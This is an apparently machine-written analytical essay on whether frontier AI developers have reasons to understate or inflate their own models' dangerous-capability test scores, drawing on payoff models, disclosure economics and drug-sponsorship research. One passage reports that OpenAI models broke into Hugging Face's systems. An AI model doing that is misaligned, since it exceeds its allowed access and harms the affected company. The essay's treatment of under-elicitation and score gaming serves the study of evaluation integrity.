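# Which result a frontier AI developer prefers when it tests its own model

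## Two kinds of test and what depends on each

Companies that build frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or close to the best that currently exist, test those models themselves before selling them. Similarly, pharmaceutical companies run or pay for clinical trials of their own drugs. In both cases, the company has a financial stake in the result. The effect of this stake is fairly well known for drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review that drew on 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies report favourable efficacy results about 1.27 times as often as other studies.

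An AI developer's preferred result is harder to predict than a drug maker's. A drug maker wants its drug to work and to do little harm, and trials measure the two separately. An AI developer also wants its product to do well, but skill at finding software flaws helps both the programmers who fix them and the attackers who exploit them, and a test of that skill gives one score for both uses. A high score helps the company sell the model, but it can also require the company, under its own safety policy, to delay the release or restrict the product. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing its new model, reports a 100% score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks and states that the model has reached the company's highest level of cyber danger.

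### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a model's score is the share it solves. Since every company can run its model on the same tasks, benchmarks let buyers and journalists rank models. They mostly serve to show off marketed capabilities, the abilities a developer advertises to customers or investors, such as coding or mathematics.

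A dangerous-capability test measures how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by developing cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's policy for such risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can test for that directly, so testers use stand-ins. OpenAI's biological tests follow the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, and check abilities such as troubleshooting laboratory work or ordering materials over the internet. Some tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on them counts as a warning. Slower and more expensive tests include attempts by experts to extract harmful help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations.

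Many dangerous-capability tests look like benchmarks, with tasks, a scoring rule and a final percentage. The two differ mostly in how people use the score, and the same score can serve both purposes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, as indicators of how capable of misbehaviour a model might be. OpenAI presented its FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores as achievements in the opening paragraph of the Astra announcement.

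Test results also depend on whether the testers leave the model's safeguards on. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may be able to explain how to make a chemical weapon and still score near zero because it refuses to answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, separates tests before safeguards, which measure the raw ability, from tests after safeguards, which measure whether the refusals hold up under attack. In tests after safeguards, the developer wants the refusals to hold. Its interest is divided over the raw ability, which it sells in one market and has to contain in another.

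### How a danger threshold works

A danger threshold is a capability level at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help.

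The consequences differ a lot. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical it needs them during development too, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what those safeguards would be. (These are the terms of April 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document.)

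A score does not trigger any of this automatically. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects it, under the oversight of a board committee. If the automated tests stay below their warning scores, the group may conclude without further testing that the model has not reached the threshold. If the company states that conclusion publicly, it is making a rule-out claim, a statement that the model is below a danger threshold. A score above the warning level leads to further testing or safeguards. A low score therefore means less work for the company, apart from any effect on sales or regulation.

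### Launch posts and system cards

Developers report the two kinds of score mainly in two documents. One is the launch post, the public announcement of a new model. Astra's launch post contains praise from business customers, prices, and long tables comparing its scores with those of rival models from Anthropic and Google. According to a note under the tables, each score is the highest achieved at any effort setting. Reporting the highest score is reasonable for a company that wants to show what its product can do.

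A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety testing. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to publishing, for major releases, what it tested, the results in each area of danger and its reasons for going ahead, although it may redact or summarise. In practice, developers have varied widely in how much detail they report. For 2024 models, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that OpenAI reported tests of o1 both before and after safeguards, Google reported only tests after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Meta offered little more than one vague sentence about weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) responds to this unevenness with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can judge whether a test supports the company's conclusion.

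The separation between the documents isn't strict. The Astra launch post has its own sections on cyber danger and on safeguards, and it refers readers to the system card for details.

### Elicitation

Suppose a school wants to know how good a student is at mathematics. It could give her twenty minutes, no calculator and one attempt. Or it could give her a full day, a calculator, a textbook and a few practice papers, let her try each problem four times and count her best answer. The same student could get very different marks on the two tests.

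Testers of AI models face the same choice. Elicitation is the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing time and further training. Much of this effort goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Under-elicitation means putting in too little effort, so the score understates what the model can do.

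OpenAI says its danger tests aim to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it commits to using the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This caution makes sense because a model that completes a cyberattack in a test is clearly able to, while one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools, and the score is the same either way. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, and readers can judge that only if the developer describes the testing in some detail.

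### Who reads the scores

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to rely on developers' claims about their models but have few ways to check them. They add that even a developer that gives outside assessors access to non-public information can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Few people in these groups see the test conditions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes the related point that benchmark results circulate far beyond the conditions that produced them. The developer's own managers also rely on the results, since they see the scores first and decide what to do about them.

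| Reader | Likely response to a high score | Likely response to a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy the model or switch to it; if the ability is dangerous, expect refusals and access limits | Stay with a rival or a cheaper model |
| Investors | Expect more revenue; if the ability is dangerous, also expect delay and legal risk | Doubt the company's lead; on a danger test, worry less about delay |
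| Regulators and legislators | Ask for proof of safeguards, run their own tests, consider stricter rules | See little reason to act |
| Insurers | Charge more or exclude the risk, if the ability is dangerous | Offer cover more readily |
| The developer's managers | Advertise the result; near a danger threshold, pay for safeguards, order more tests or hold the release | Train the model further; on a danger test, release it without extra safeguards |

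Most of these entries are inferences from what each reader has at stake, but the managers' row has more direct support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. It's hard to say how much of the wider slowdown that summer came from the score, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Astra evidence as one of two developments behind its tighter safeguards. The other was an incident in which OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI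 company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow the pace of releases.

Governments are a more complicated audience than the table shows, because a regulator may worry about a model that excels at cyberattacks while a defence ministry in the same government wants it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A company that hopes for government contracts or political support could therefore want officials to see a high score even on a dangerous capability.

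### Preference, distortion and generous interpretation

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt of a study's results or conclusions towards what its funder wants. Detecting it takes many studies, because any single study that pleases its funder may be correct.

People who accuse a company of biased testing may mean only that the company prefers one result. Medicine calls this a conflict of interest, which the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. The conflict exists whether or not the interest influences anyone, so pointing it out is a judgment about the situation, not an accusation against the person in it. The FrontierMath benchmark is an AI example. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI funded its creation, that both sides kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI released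 its o3 model, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. These facts establish that OpenAI had an interest and an opportunity, but not that it trained on the problems.

Distortion is a stronger charge. It means that something in the design, conduct or reporting of the test moved the result away from what a disinterested tester would have found. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* lists examples from medicine, such as giving the competitor's drug at a poor dose or leaving unwelcome results unpublished. AI testing has close equivalents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites companies that tested many variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that AI tests have no proctors, and that training on test questions or reporting only selected results often falls within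 current norms. These AI practices all raise a score, whereas under-elicitation lowers it and needs no dishonesty, because a team can just stop looking once it has the answer it hoped for.

People disagree about how much the source of a study's funding should count as evidence. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that industry funding damages the integrity of research only through mechanisms that can affect any study, whoever pays for it. On that view, a critic has to find the weak comparison or the missing result, and the name of the funder proves nothing. This seems right for a single test but less convincing for a long series of tests, where a consistent pattern of results favouring the funder would be worth knowing about even if nobody could yet explain it.

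Generous interpretation overstates how favourable a result is without changing the number. Medical researchers call this "spin". *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* gives the example of presenting a statistically nonsignificant result as an effect. Cochrane's reviewers counted favourable results and favourable conclusions separately, so bias in the measurements can be distinguished from bias in the summaries. An AI developer has plenty of room to bias its summaries because its threshold decisions depend on judgment. For example, if a model scores just under the warning level on a weapons test and the company writes that the model poses no meaningful risk, the score may be accurate but the company's claim too generous.

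Each charge needs different evidence. A company's finances and policies can show what it prefers. To detect distortion, someone has to repeat the test, ideally with more effort than the company put in, or find out how the company ran it. Comparing the company's conclusions with its own numbers is enough to detect generous interpretation.

### Three possible answers

A developer's two-sided interest could change the lesson from drug research in one of three ways. It could weaken the bias, because a company gains less from skewing a score in either direction if a high score brings both sales and restrictions. It could reverse the bias, so that a developer's danger tests understate what its model can do, whereas a drug maker's trials overstate what its product can do, though the error would still serve the company's interest. Or the direction of the bias could depend on circumstances, such as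 how close the model is to a threshold, which readers matter most at the time and what rivals have just released.

The argument that the two pressures weaken each other holds only if both act on the same score. If a company reports coding results in its launch post and bioweapons results in its system card, it could overstate the coding score and understate the bioweapons score. The two errors might average out across all its published scores, but a customer and a regulator would each still have a wrong number.

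## What the incentives predict

A small payoff model can show when a developer gains by misreporting a score, and in which direction. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real company. Suppose a developer publishes a test score between 0 and 100. Each reported point earns it 1 in sales. A reported score of 70 or more crosses a danger threshold and leads to safeguards and delay that cost 20. Each point of difference between the reported and true scores costs 2 in expected penalties and lost trust.

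Distortion here includes testing with a weak harness as well as printing a false number. The penalty is an average over the distortions that outsiders catch and those they miss. If they catch one in ten, for example, an average penalty of 2 per point means that the company loses 20 per point when they catch one.

### One score or two

In the first case, a single score serves both purposes, as it might in a cyber test. If the honest score is 75 and the developer reports it, the developer gains 75 and loses 20 to safeguards, for a net payoff of 55. If it reports 69 instead, it gains 69, loses nothing to safeguards and loses 12 for the six points of distortion. Its net payoff is then 57, so understating is slightly better for the developer. If the honest score is 90, reporting it yields 70 and reporting 69 yields 27, because 21 points of distortion subtract 42, much more than the 20 for safeguards.

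Each point of understatement costs 3 (1 in lost sales and 2 in penalties), and getting under the threshold saves 20. Understating therefore pays only when the honest score is less than 20/3 (about 6.7) points above 69.

Now suppose that sales depend on a coding benchmark and the threshold depends on a separate weapons test. The developer can understate the weapons score without losing customers, so each point of understatement reduces the developer's payoff by only 2. The range in which understating benefits the developer widens to 10 points above 69.

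| Honest danger score | Payoff if honest (shared score) | Payoff if reported as 69 (shared score) | Gain from understating (shared score) | Gain from understating (separate tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 67 | +17 | +18 |
| 72 | 52 | 63 | +11 | +14 |
| 75 | 55 | 57 | +2 | +8 |
| 76 | 56 | 55 | −1 | +6 |
| 80 | 60 | 47 | −13 | −2 |
| 90 | 70 | 27 | −43 | −22 |

More generally, suppose safeguards cost S, each point of score earns v in sales, and each point of distortion costs c. It is then profitable to understate a score that is up to S/(v + c) points above the highest safe score when the tests overlap, or up to S/c points above it when they don't. Overlap shrinks this range by a third with these numbers, but doesn't eliminate it unless safeguards are free.

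These incentives should lead developers to understate scores mainly when a model's honest score is just above a threshold. A developer whose model scores 50 or 95 has no reason to understate the result. With enough published scores, an outsider might notice a pile-up at 69 and a gap between 70 and 75. Real thresholds are less sharp than this, because a committee decides whether a model has crossed one by judging the results of several tests.

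The most tempting distortions are also the smallest, because a developer gains most when its honest score is 70 and it has to lose only one point. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the score of a model that solves 70% of such tasks on average has a standard error of about 4.6 points from chance alone. Two honest testers who each drew their own 100 tasks could easily get results six points apart. It would therefore be hard to tell from a single outside retest whether a developer had lowered its score slightly or had been a bit unlucky.

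### Changing the assumptions

A company that restricted its last model at the same threshold has already paid for most of the filters and monitoring. If crossing the threshold again costs 2 instead of 20, the company gains from understating a score only within two-thirds of a point of 69, so it never gains on a test with whole-number scores. A company is therefore most tempted to understate the score of its first model to reach a threshold, and is tempted again at the next threshold if that one requires new safeguards.

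Sometimes a developer can sell the dangerous skill. Suppose security firms and defence ministries pay an extra 30 for a model above the threshold. Crossing the threshold now brings a net gain of 10. A developer with an honest score of 65 keeps 65 if it reports that score and 70 if it reports 70, so it prefers to overstate. The same holds for any honest score from 61 to 69.

A rival's result can also give a developer reason to misreport its own. If beating a rival's score of 78 brings a bonus of 15, the developer with an honest score of 75 does best by reporting 79. Its payoff is then 66, compared with 55 for reporting honestly and 57 for reporting a score below the threshold.

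So far, the penalty for each point of distortion has been larger than the benefit of each extra point of score. If outsiders can barely check anything and the penalty falls to 0.5, developers with honest scores below 69 inflate them to 69, and those at 74 or above report 100. Those from 70 to 73, just above the threshold, lower their scores to 69. Weak checking would thus lead developers to inflate scores across most of the range.

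The developer also needs the true figure for its own decisions, such as how closely to guard the model and whether its own staff can safely use it. If it has to rely on the number it publishes, and each point of error adds a loss of 2 from bad decisions, the range in which it gains by understating a shared score shrinks from 6.7 points to 4. It could avoid that loss by keeping an accurate score private and publishing a lower one, but that would be a knowing lie, and a whistleblower or a court could find the record. Under-elicitation is more comfortable because it leaves no true figure in the files, but it also means the company doesn't know what its own model can do.

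### When silence is informative

A developer can also publish no score. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why silence shouldn't help a seller with something to hide. His example is a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague statement, but may not lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards.

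If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best goods speaks up first, then the second-best has to speak up to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down.

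Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. If the buyer responds sensibly to every report, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. However, Milgrom pointed out that this depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can check both the product data and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

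Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result reported. Similarly, if a company ran fifty benchmarks and published ten in a launch post, its customers should assume that the other forty went no better than the weakest of the ten, but they can do this only if they know that the other forty were run.

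Unravelling fails when buyers don't know whether the seller has a result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a quality test that is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell the bad results from the inconclusive ones. Suppose a seller tests 100 products, half of them good, and the test is inconclusive for 20, of which ten are good. The seller announces the 40 it knows are good and says nothing about the other 60. One in six of those 60 is good, so buyers will pay something even for the 40 the seller knows are bad. If the test were always conclusive, buyers could infer that any product the seller said nothing about was bad.

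A seller can hide less when readers know more about what it knows. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye) models investors who may learn whether a firm has received information, and the firm withholds less as they become more likely to learn this. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) studies products with possible harmful effects that some consumers have never thought about. A firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of consumers is unaware, because disclosure would alert them.

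If one AI developer doesn't report its FrontierMath score when all its rivals do, readers will infer that the score was poor. They usually can't infer anything from silence about an in-house danger test, such as a weapons test that the company designed itself, ran once and never mentioned, because outsiders don't know the test was run. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, which is what Milgrom's buyer needs to be able to check. A policy or law that lists the required tests in advance would help, because readers would then know which results to ask for.

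### Two difficulties with danger scores

Everyone knows that the apple seller wants buyers to think the box is full. A developer with a dual-use cyber score has two audiences, and if it doesn't publish the score, a customer may suspect that the model is weak while a regulator may suspect that it is dangerous. If both know that the test exists, withholding the score could hurt the developer with both of them, although neither can be sure whether it is hiding a low score or a high one.

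The second difficulty is that danger scores give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a worried reader wants an upper bound. Grossman's buyer can infer "exactly six" from "at least six" because the seller would have claimed seven if that were true. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has no such incentive to report a higher score, so if it reports that its model completed at least 40% of the attacks in a test, readers can't infer that it would have mentioned 60%. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that policymakers keep a safety margin above the reported results. This is sensible, but it leaves open how large the margin should be.

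A rule-out claim gives an upper limit on what a model can do, but readers can't check that limit directly. Grossman distinguished claims that patients can verify, such as which medical school a doctor attended, from claims they can't, such as being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model can't help a novice make a known weapon" is closer to the second kind, because readers can't rule out that the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability.

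Grossman suggested that sellers can vouch for qualities buyers can't verify by offering a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly accept liability for the harms it says its model can't cause. This would work for modest harms, but a promise to pay means little for the severe harms that danger thresholds cover, because the bill could bankrupt the company.

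### How much developers disclose in practice

Full unravelling is rare even in ordinary markets, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why sellers don't disclose more. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites food labels, on which makers of healthier products voluntarily list nutrition facts and makers of less healthy ones often don't. It argues that AI companies can similarly choose which benchmark results to publish, and that withholding results benefits them when no enforceable rule prevents it.

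The best figures on disclosure by AI developers come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies out of 100 for openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index changed many of its criteria and added new companies. Most companies published evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Informed readers know that this overlap matters, so on the simple theory they should assume the worst when a company doesn't disclose it, and companies with little overlap should be quick to say so. That hasn't happened, either because readers don't penalise the silence enough or because the companies haven't measured the overlap.

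Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The threat of regulation may also lead developers to disclose only as much as they need to. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that fear stricter disclosure rules. These firms voluntarily reveal more, but mostly just enough to prevent those rules. A developer facing the same threat might publish a long system card but leave out a result that would worry legislators.

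### When the evaluator keeps the test secret

The disclosure papers are about what a seller will reveal about an existing product, but a developer can also change the product to suit the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and other researchers at Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game between a developer and an evaluator who wants models to do well at every task that matters to society. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others.

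The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing the test tasks. The developer sees both and then builds its model. Finally, the evaluator draws the tasks and posts the score. The developer's payoff is that score, and the evaluator's payoff is the model's average performance on all tasks, weighted by importance.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks that leaves some out, the developer will build for the list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society. They then consider an evaluator that draws one task at random from a secret set. The developer doesn't know which task will be drawn, so it does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, including some the evaluator doesn't know about.

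The guarantee is weaker the less closely the developer's beliefs about the test match the true importance of the tasks. The shortfall from the social optimum is at most 4B times the total variation distance between the two, where B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on one task. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The shortfall can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25.

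Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. A score based on one task is very noisy, so evaluators want to use more, but the developer learns from each published round what the evaluator tends to ask. In simulations with tasks from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the developer's model drifted away from the social optimum over repeated rounds, and it drifted faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. The drift reversed when the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its own coverage. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which the paper describes as the default for many benchmarks.

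These results apply to marketed capabilities much better than to danger tests. In the game, a higher score is always better for the developer, no threshold makes a high score hurt the developer, and nobody misreports or under-elicits. The game therefore can't model a developer that aims to score just below a threshold. One could extend it by penalizing high scores on dangerous tasks. A developer facing a fixed public list might then train its model to fail only those tasks, while a secret random draw would push it to remove the ability more broadly, as a regulator would want. But this works only if the evaluator runs the test, because a developer running it could use a poor harness on every task without knowing the tasks in advance. Truong and colleagues also concede that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

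### Disagreement inside the company

All these models simplify by treating the company as one decision-maker. A product manager may want a low danger score so that the launch can go ahead. A safety researcher may want a high one because it justifies more staff, or because she is worried. The engineers who trained the model may want a high score on everything. Owners and managers can also want different things. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye also remarked that shareholders may sometimes benefit from the release of even commercially sensitive information.

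If these people pull in different directions, it might seem that the company has no preference to predict. I think this goes too far...

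## What drug and animal studies show about sponsors, benefits and harms

A drug company also wants to find a large benefit and few side effects, but it normally measures them separately. In a trial of a cholesterol drug, for example, it uses blood tests to measure how far cholesterol fell and patients' reports to count how many had muscle pain. The company could therefore exaggerate the benefit and understate the harm at the same time.

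The separation isn't complete, though, because a drug's benefits and harms both depend on the dose. A company that raises the dose to get a bigger benefit often gets more side effects too.

### Benefits in clinical trials

Cochrane's 2017 review gives the broadest picture of how funding relates to results. The reviewers took papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies with others, and pooled the comparisons into risk ratios. Each ratio is the share of company-sponsored studies with some outcome divided by the share of other studies with the same outcome. The ratio was 1.27 for favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 for favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did, with an interval of 70 to 82.

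These ratios are based on counts of studies, so they don't show how much better the drugs looked. Nineteen papers compared effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently for the reviewers to pool the results.

Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The company-sponsored studies did no worse in assigning patients to treatments, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, points out that companies and their contractors usually design, analyse and write up the trials they pay for. They can choose the competing drug, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial and the measure of success. A trial can then follow its plan exactly and still favour the sponsor, because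 the plan made a good result likely.

Part of the gap could come from how companies select drugs for trials. A company has usually studied a drug for years before it pays for a large trial, and it drops weak candidates along the way, so the drugs that reach company trials may work more often than the treatments other researchers test. A risk ratio can't show how much of the gap comes from this selection and how much comes from biased design.

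More recent trials fit the same pattern. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, 409 of which had industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80.2% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since doctors tend to cite trials of treatments that work. The full protocol was available for 92% of the 303 trials funded only by industry, against 72% of the other trials, but data had already been shared for only one of the 303.

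### Too little evidence on harms

For favourable harms results, meaning results that make the product look safe, Cochrane's risk ratio was 1.37, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93. The interval includes both 1, the value for no difference, and 1.27, the ratio for efficacy, so the data fit no sponsor bias on side effects as well as a bias as large as the one for efficacy. If 30 of every 100 other studies made the product look safe, the figure for company-sponsored studies could be anywhere from 19 to 88. The estimate rests on only four papers, and Cochrane rated the quality of this evidence as very low.

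The result seemed much clearer in the earlier 2012 edition, which pooled three papers covering 561 studies and found a ratio of 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27), as summarised in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013). Confidence intervals normally narrow as evidence accumulates. When one widens this much, it is usually because the newer results disagree with the older ones.

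The earlier figure may mostly describe a single class of drugs, inhaled corticosteroids, which are mainly used for asthma. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compared 275 manufacturer-funded studies with 229 that had no pharmaceutical funding. It reported that 34.5% of the manufacturer-funded studies found a statistically significant increase in side effects, compared with 65.1% of the others. The remaining 65.5% of the funded studies and 34.9% of the others found no such increase, a ratio of about 1.88. These 504 studies probably make up most of the 561, since Seehusen and Koren mention the corticosteroid research as part of the review's evidence.

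No clear gap remained once the researchers accounted for how the studies were designed. Funded studies more often had features, such as particular doses or parallel groups, that tended to go with fewer findings of harm. With these features held constant, the funded studies found significant side effects 0.94 times as often as the others (0.77 to 1.15).

This adjustment doesn't clear the sponsors, because they choose the designs. A company that expects trouble at high doses can test a low one and still publish accurate numbers. Or the company may simply be testing the dose that most patients take, while independent researchers who suspect a problem look for it at higher doses. The statistics would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the company chose its design, or at least whether the dose matched ordinary medical practice.

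Comparing funders also can't reveal harms that everybody leaves out. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* cites a survey of 185 randomised trials published in major medical journals in 1997. Of the trial reports, 14% didn't mention adverse reactions, and only 16% described how the researchers had identified them. The paper also describes a serious omission in a study of the painkiller rofecoxib that Merck, its maker, published in 2000. The study could have revealed a risk to the heart, but Merck had applied an undisclosed cut-off date that excluded some events. Rofecoxib stayed on the market until 2004.

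### Statins in animals

Researchers test drugs in animals before giving them to patients, and at that stage a company may want a different result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) covers 63 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. All measured atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty plaque in the arteries, and most used rabbits or mice.

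The studies measured plaque area, vessel thickness and other quantities on different scales, so the team converted each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between treated and untreated animals divided by the spread among individual animals. A value of −1 means the treated animals had one standard deviation less disease.

Across the 49 studies with usable data, the average was −1.25. The 23 studies without industry money averaged −1.99, the three funded only by industry averaged −0.73, and the twelve with mixed funding averaged −0.67. Three studies alone would be weak evidence, but the mixed-funding average is almost the same as theirs. The gap remained when the team compared only blinded studies, or only studies that accounted for all their animals. So the drugs looked less effective when companies paid, the opposite of the pattern in clinical trials. Krauth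 and colleagues note that in human trials comparing statins with other drugs, results had tended to favour the sponsor's product.

Simple counts of favourable results point the same way, but less firmly. Nine of the 17 studies with some industry funding and quantitative results favoured the statin, against 18 of the 25 without industry funding. The risk ratio of 0.74 has an interval of 0.44 to 1.23, so this difference could be chance. (The paper's text gives the first count as nine of 19, but its own table lists 17 such studies, and 0.74 is the ratio that 17 produces.)

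The written conclusions tended the other way, favouring the statin in 18 of the 19 studies with some industry funding and in 21 of the 28 without, a ratio of 1.26 (0.99 to 1.60).

Krauth and colleagues suggest a financial reason for the low estimates. Clinical trials are expensive, and a cautious estimate from animals could save a company from paying for trials of drugs that will never reach the market. Once clinical trials begin, a high estimate helps to get the drug approved. This explanation is conjecture, since nothing in the 63 studies shows what any sponsor wanted, and 45 of the 47 with a disclosed sponsor didn't report whether the sponsor took part in the research.

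The conjecture also has a weakness, because a company deciding whether to pay for a trial needs an accurate estimate more than a low one. An estimate that is too low could lead it to abandon a good drug. To guard against false hopes, it can instead require a large effect before going ahead.

Macleod (2014) avoids this problem in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, a commentary on the study, by suggesting that company-sponsored animal research may be better done. If so, the lower figures are closer to the truth. Macleod points out that companies often fail to reproduce academic findings. Bayer's scientists found inconsistencies in 43 of 65 studies they tried to replicate, and Amgen's could replicate only six of 53 "landmark" studies. An academic gains from a striking publication even if the drug later fails, whereas a company that believes a false result has to pay for the failed trial.

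Timing also counts against the idea that companies were saving money on trials. The animal studies appeared between 1991 and 2012, and Macleod notes that companies have already spent most of the money for statin trials. An animal study from 2010 couldn't save a company the cost of a trial it had finished years before. Comparing industry-funded studies from before and after the main human trials would help, although there may be too few to show anything.

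The analysis sorted funders only into industry and non-industry, so it's also unclear whether a sponsor sold the statin or a rival product. Nine of the 19 studies with some industry funding compared a statin with another kind of drug, so some sponsors may have hoped the statin would do badly. Unpublished studies could also affect the comparison. Krauth and colleagues cite a Dutch survey of animal laboratories in which publication bias appeared more common in industry-sponsored research.

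Sismondo reasons that the gap in clinical trials must come from the companies, because there is no reason for non-industry funding to bias results in any consistent direction. But if academics also benefit from large effects, as Macleod's explanation implies, non-industry studies are biased too. In animal research, this could make sound company results look cautious. In clinical trials, it would mean that the ratio of 1.27 understates the bias in industry results.

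### Glitazones in animals

None of the 63 statin studies assessed side effects, so they contain no information about harm. In *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship*, Abdel‐Sattar, Krauth and colleagues (2015) applied nearly the same method to 112 animal studies of glitazones, a class of diabetes drugs. Glitazones lower blood glucose but often cause weight gain, so the team could examine both a benefit and a harm in the same set of studies.

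This time, studies funded only by industry reported larger effects on both glucose and weight. Glucose fell by an average of 3.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in studies without industry funding, and weight rose by 5.00, compared with 0.30. The table shows these averages beside the statin results, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Funding | Statins: atherosclerosis | Glitazones: blood glucose | Glitazones: weight |
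|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | −0.73 (3) | −3.41 (6) | +5.00 (4) |
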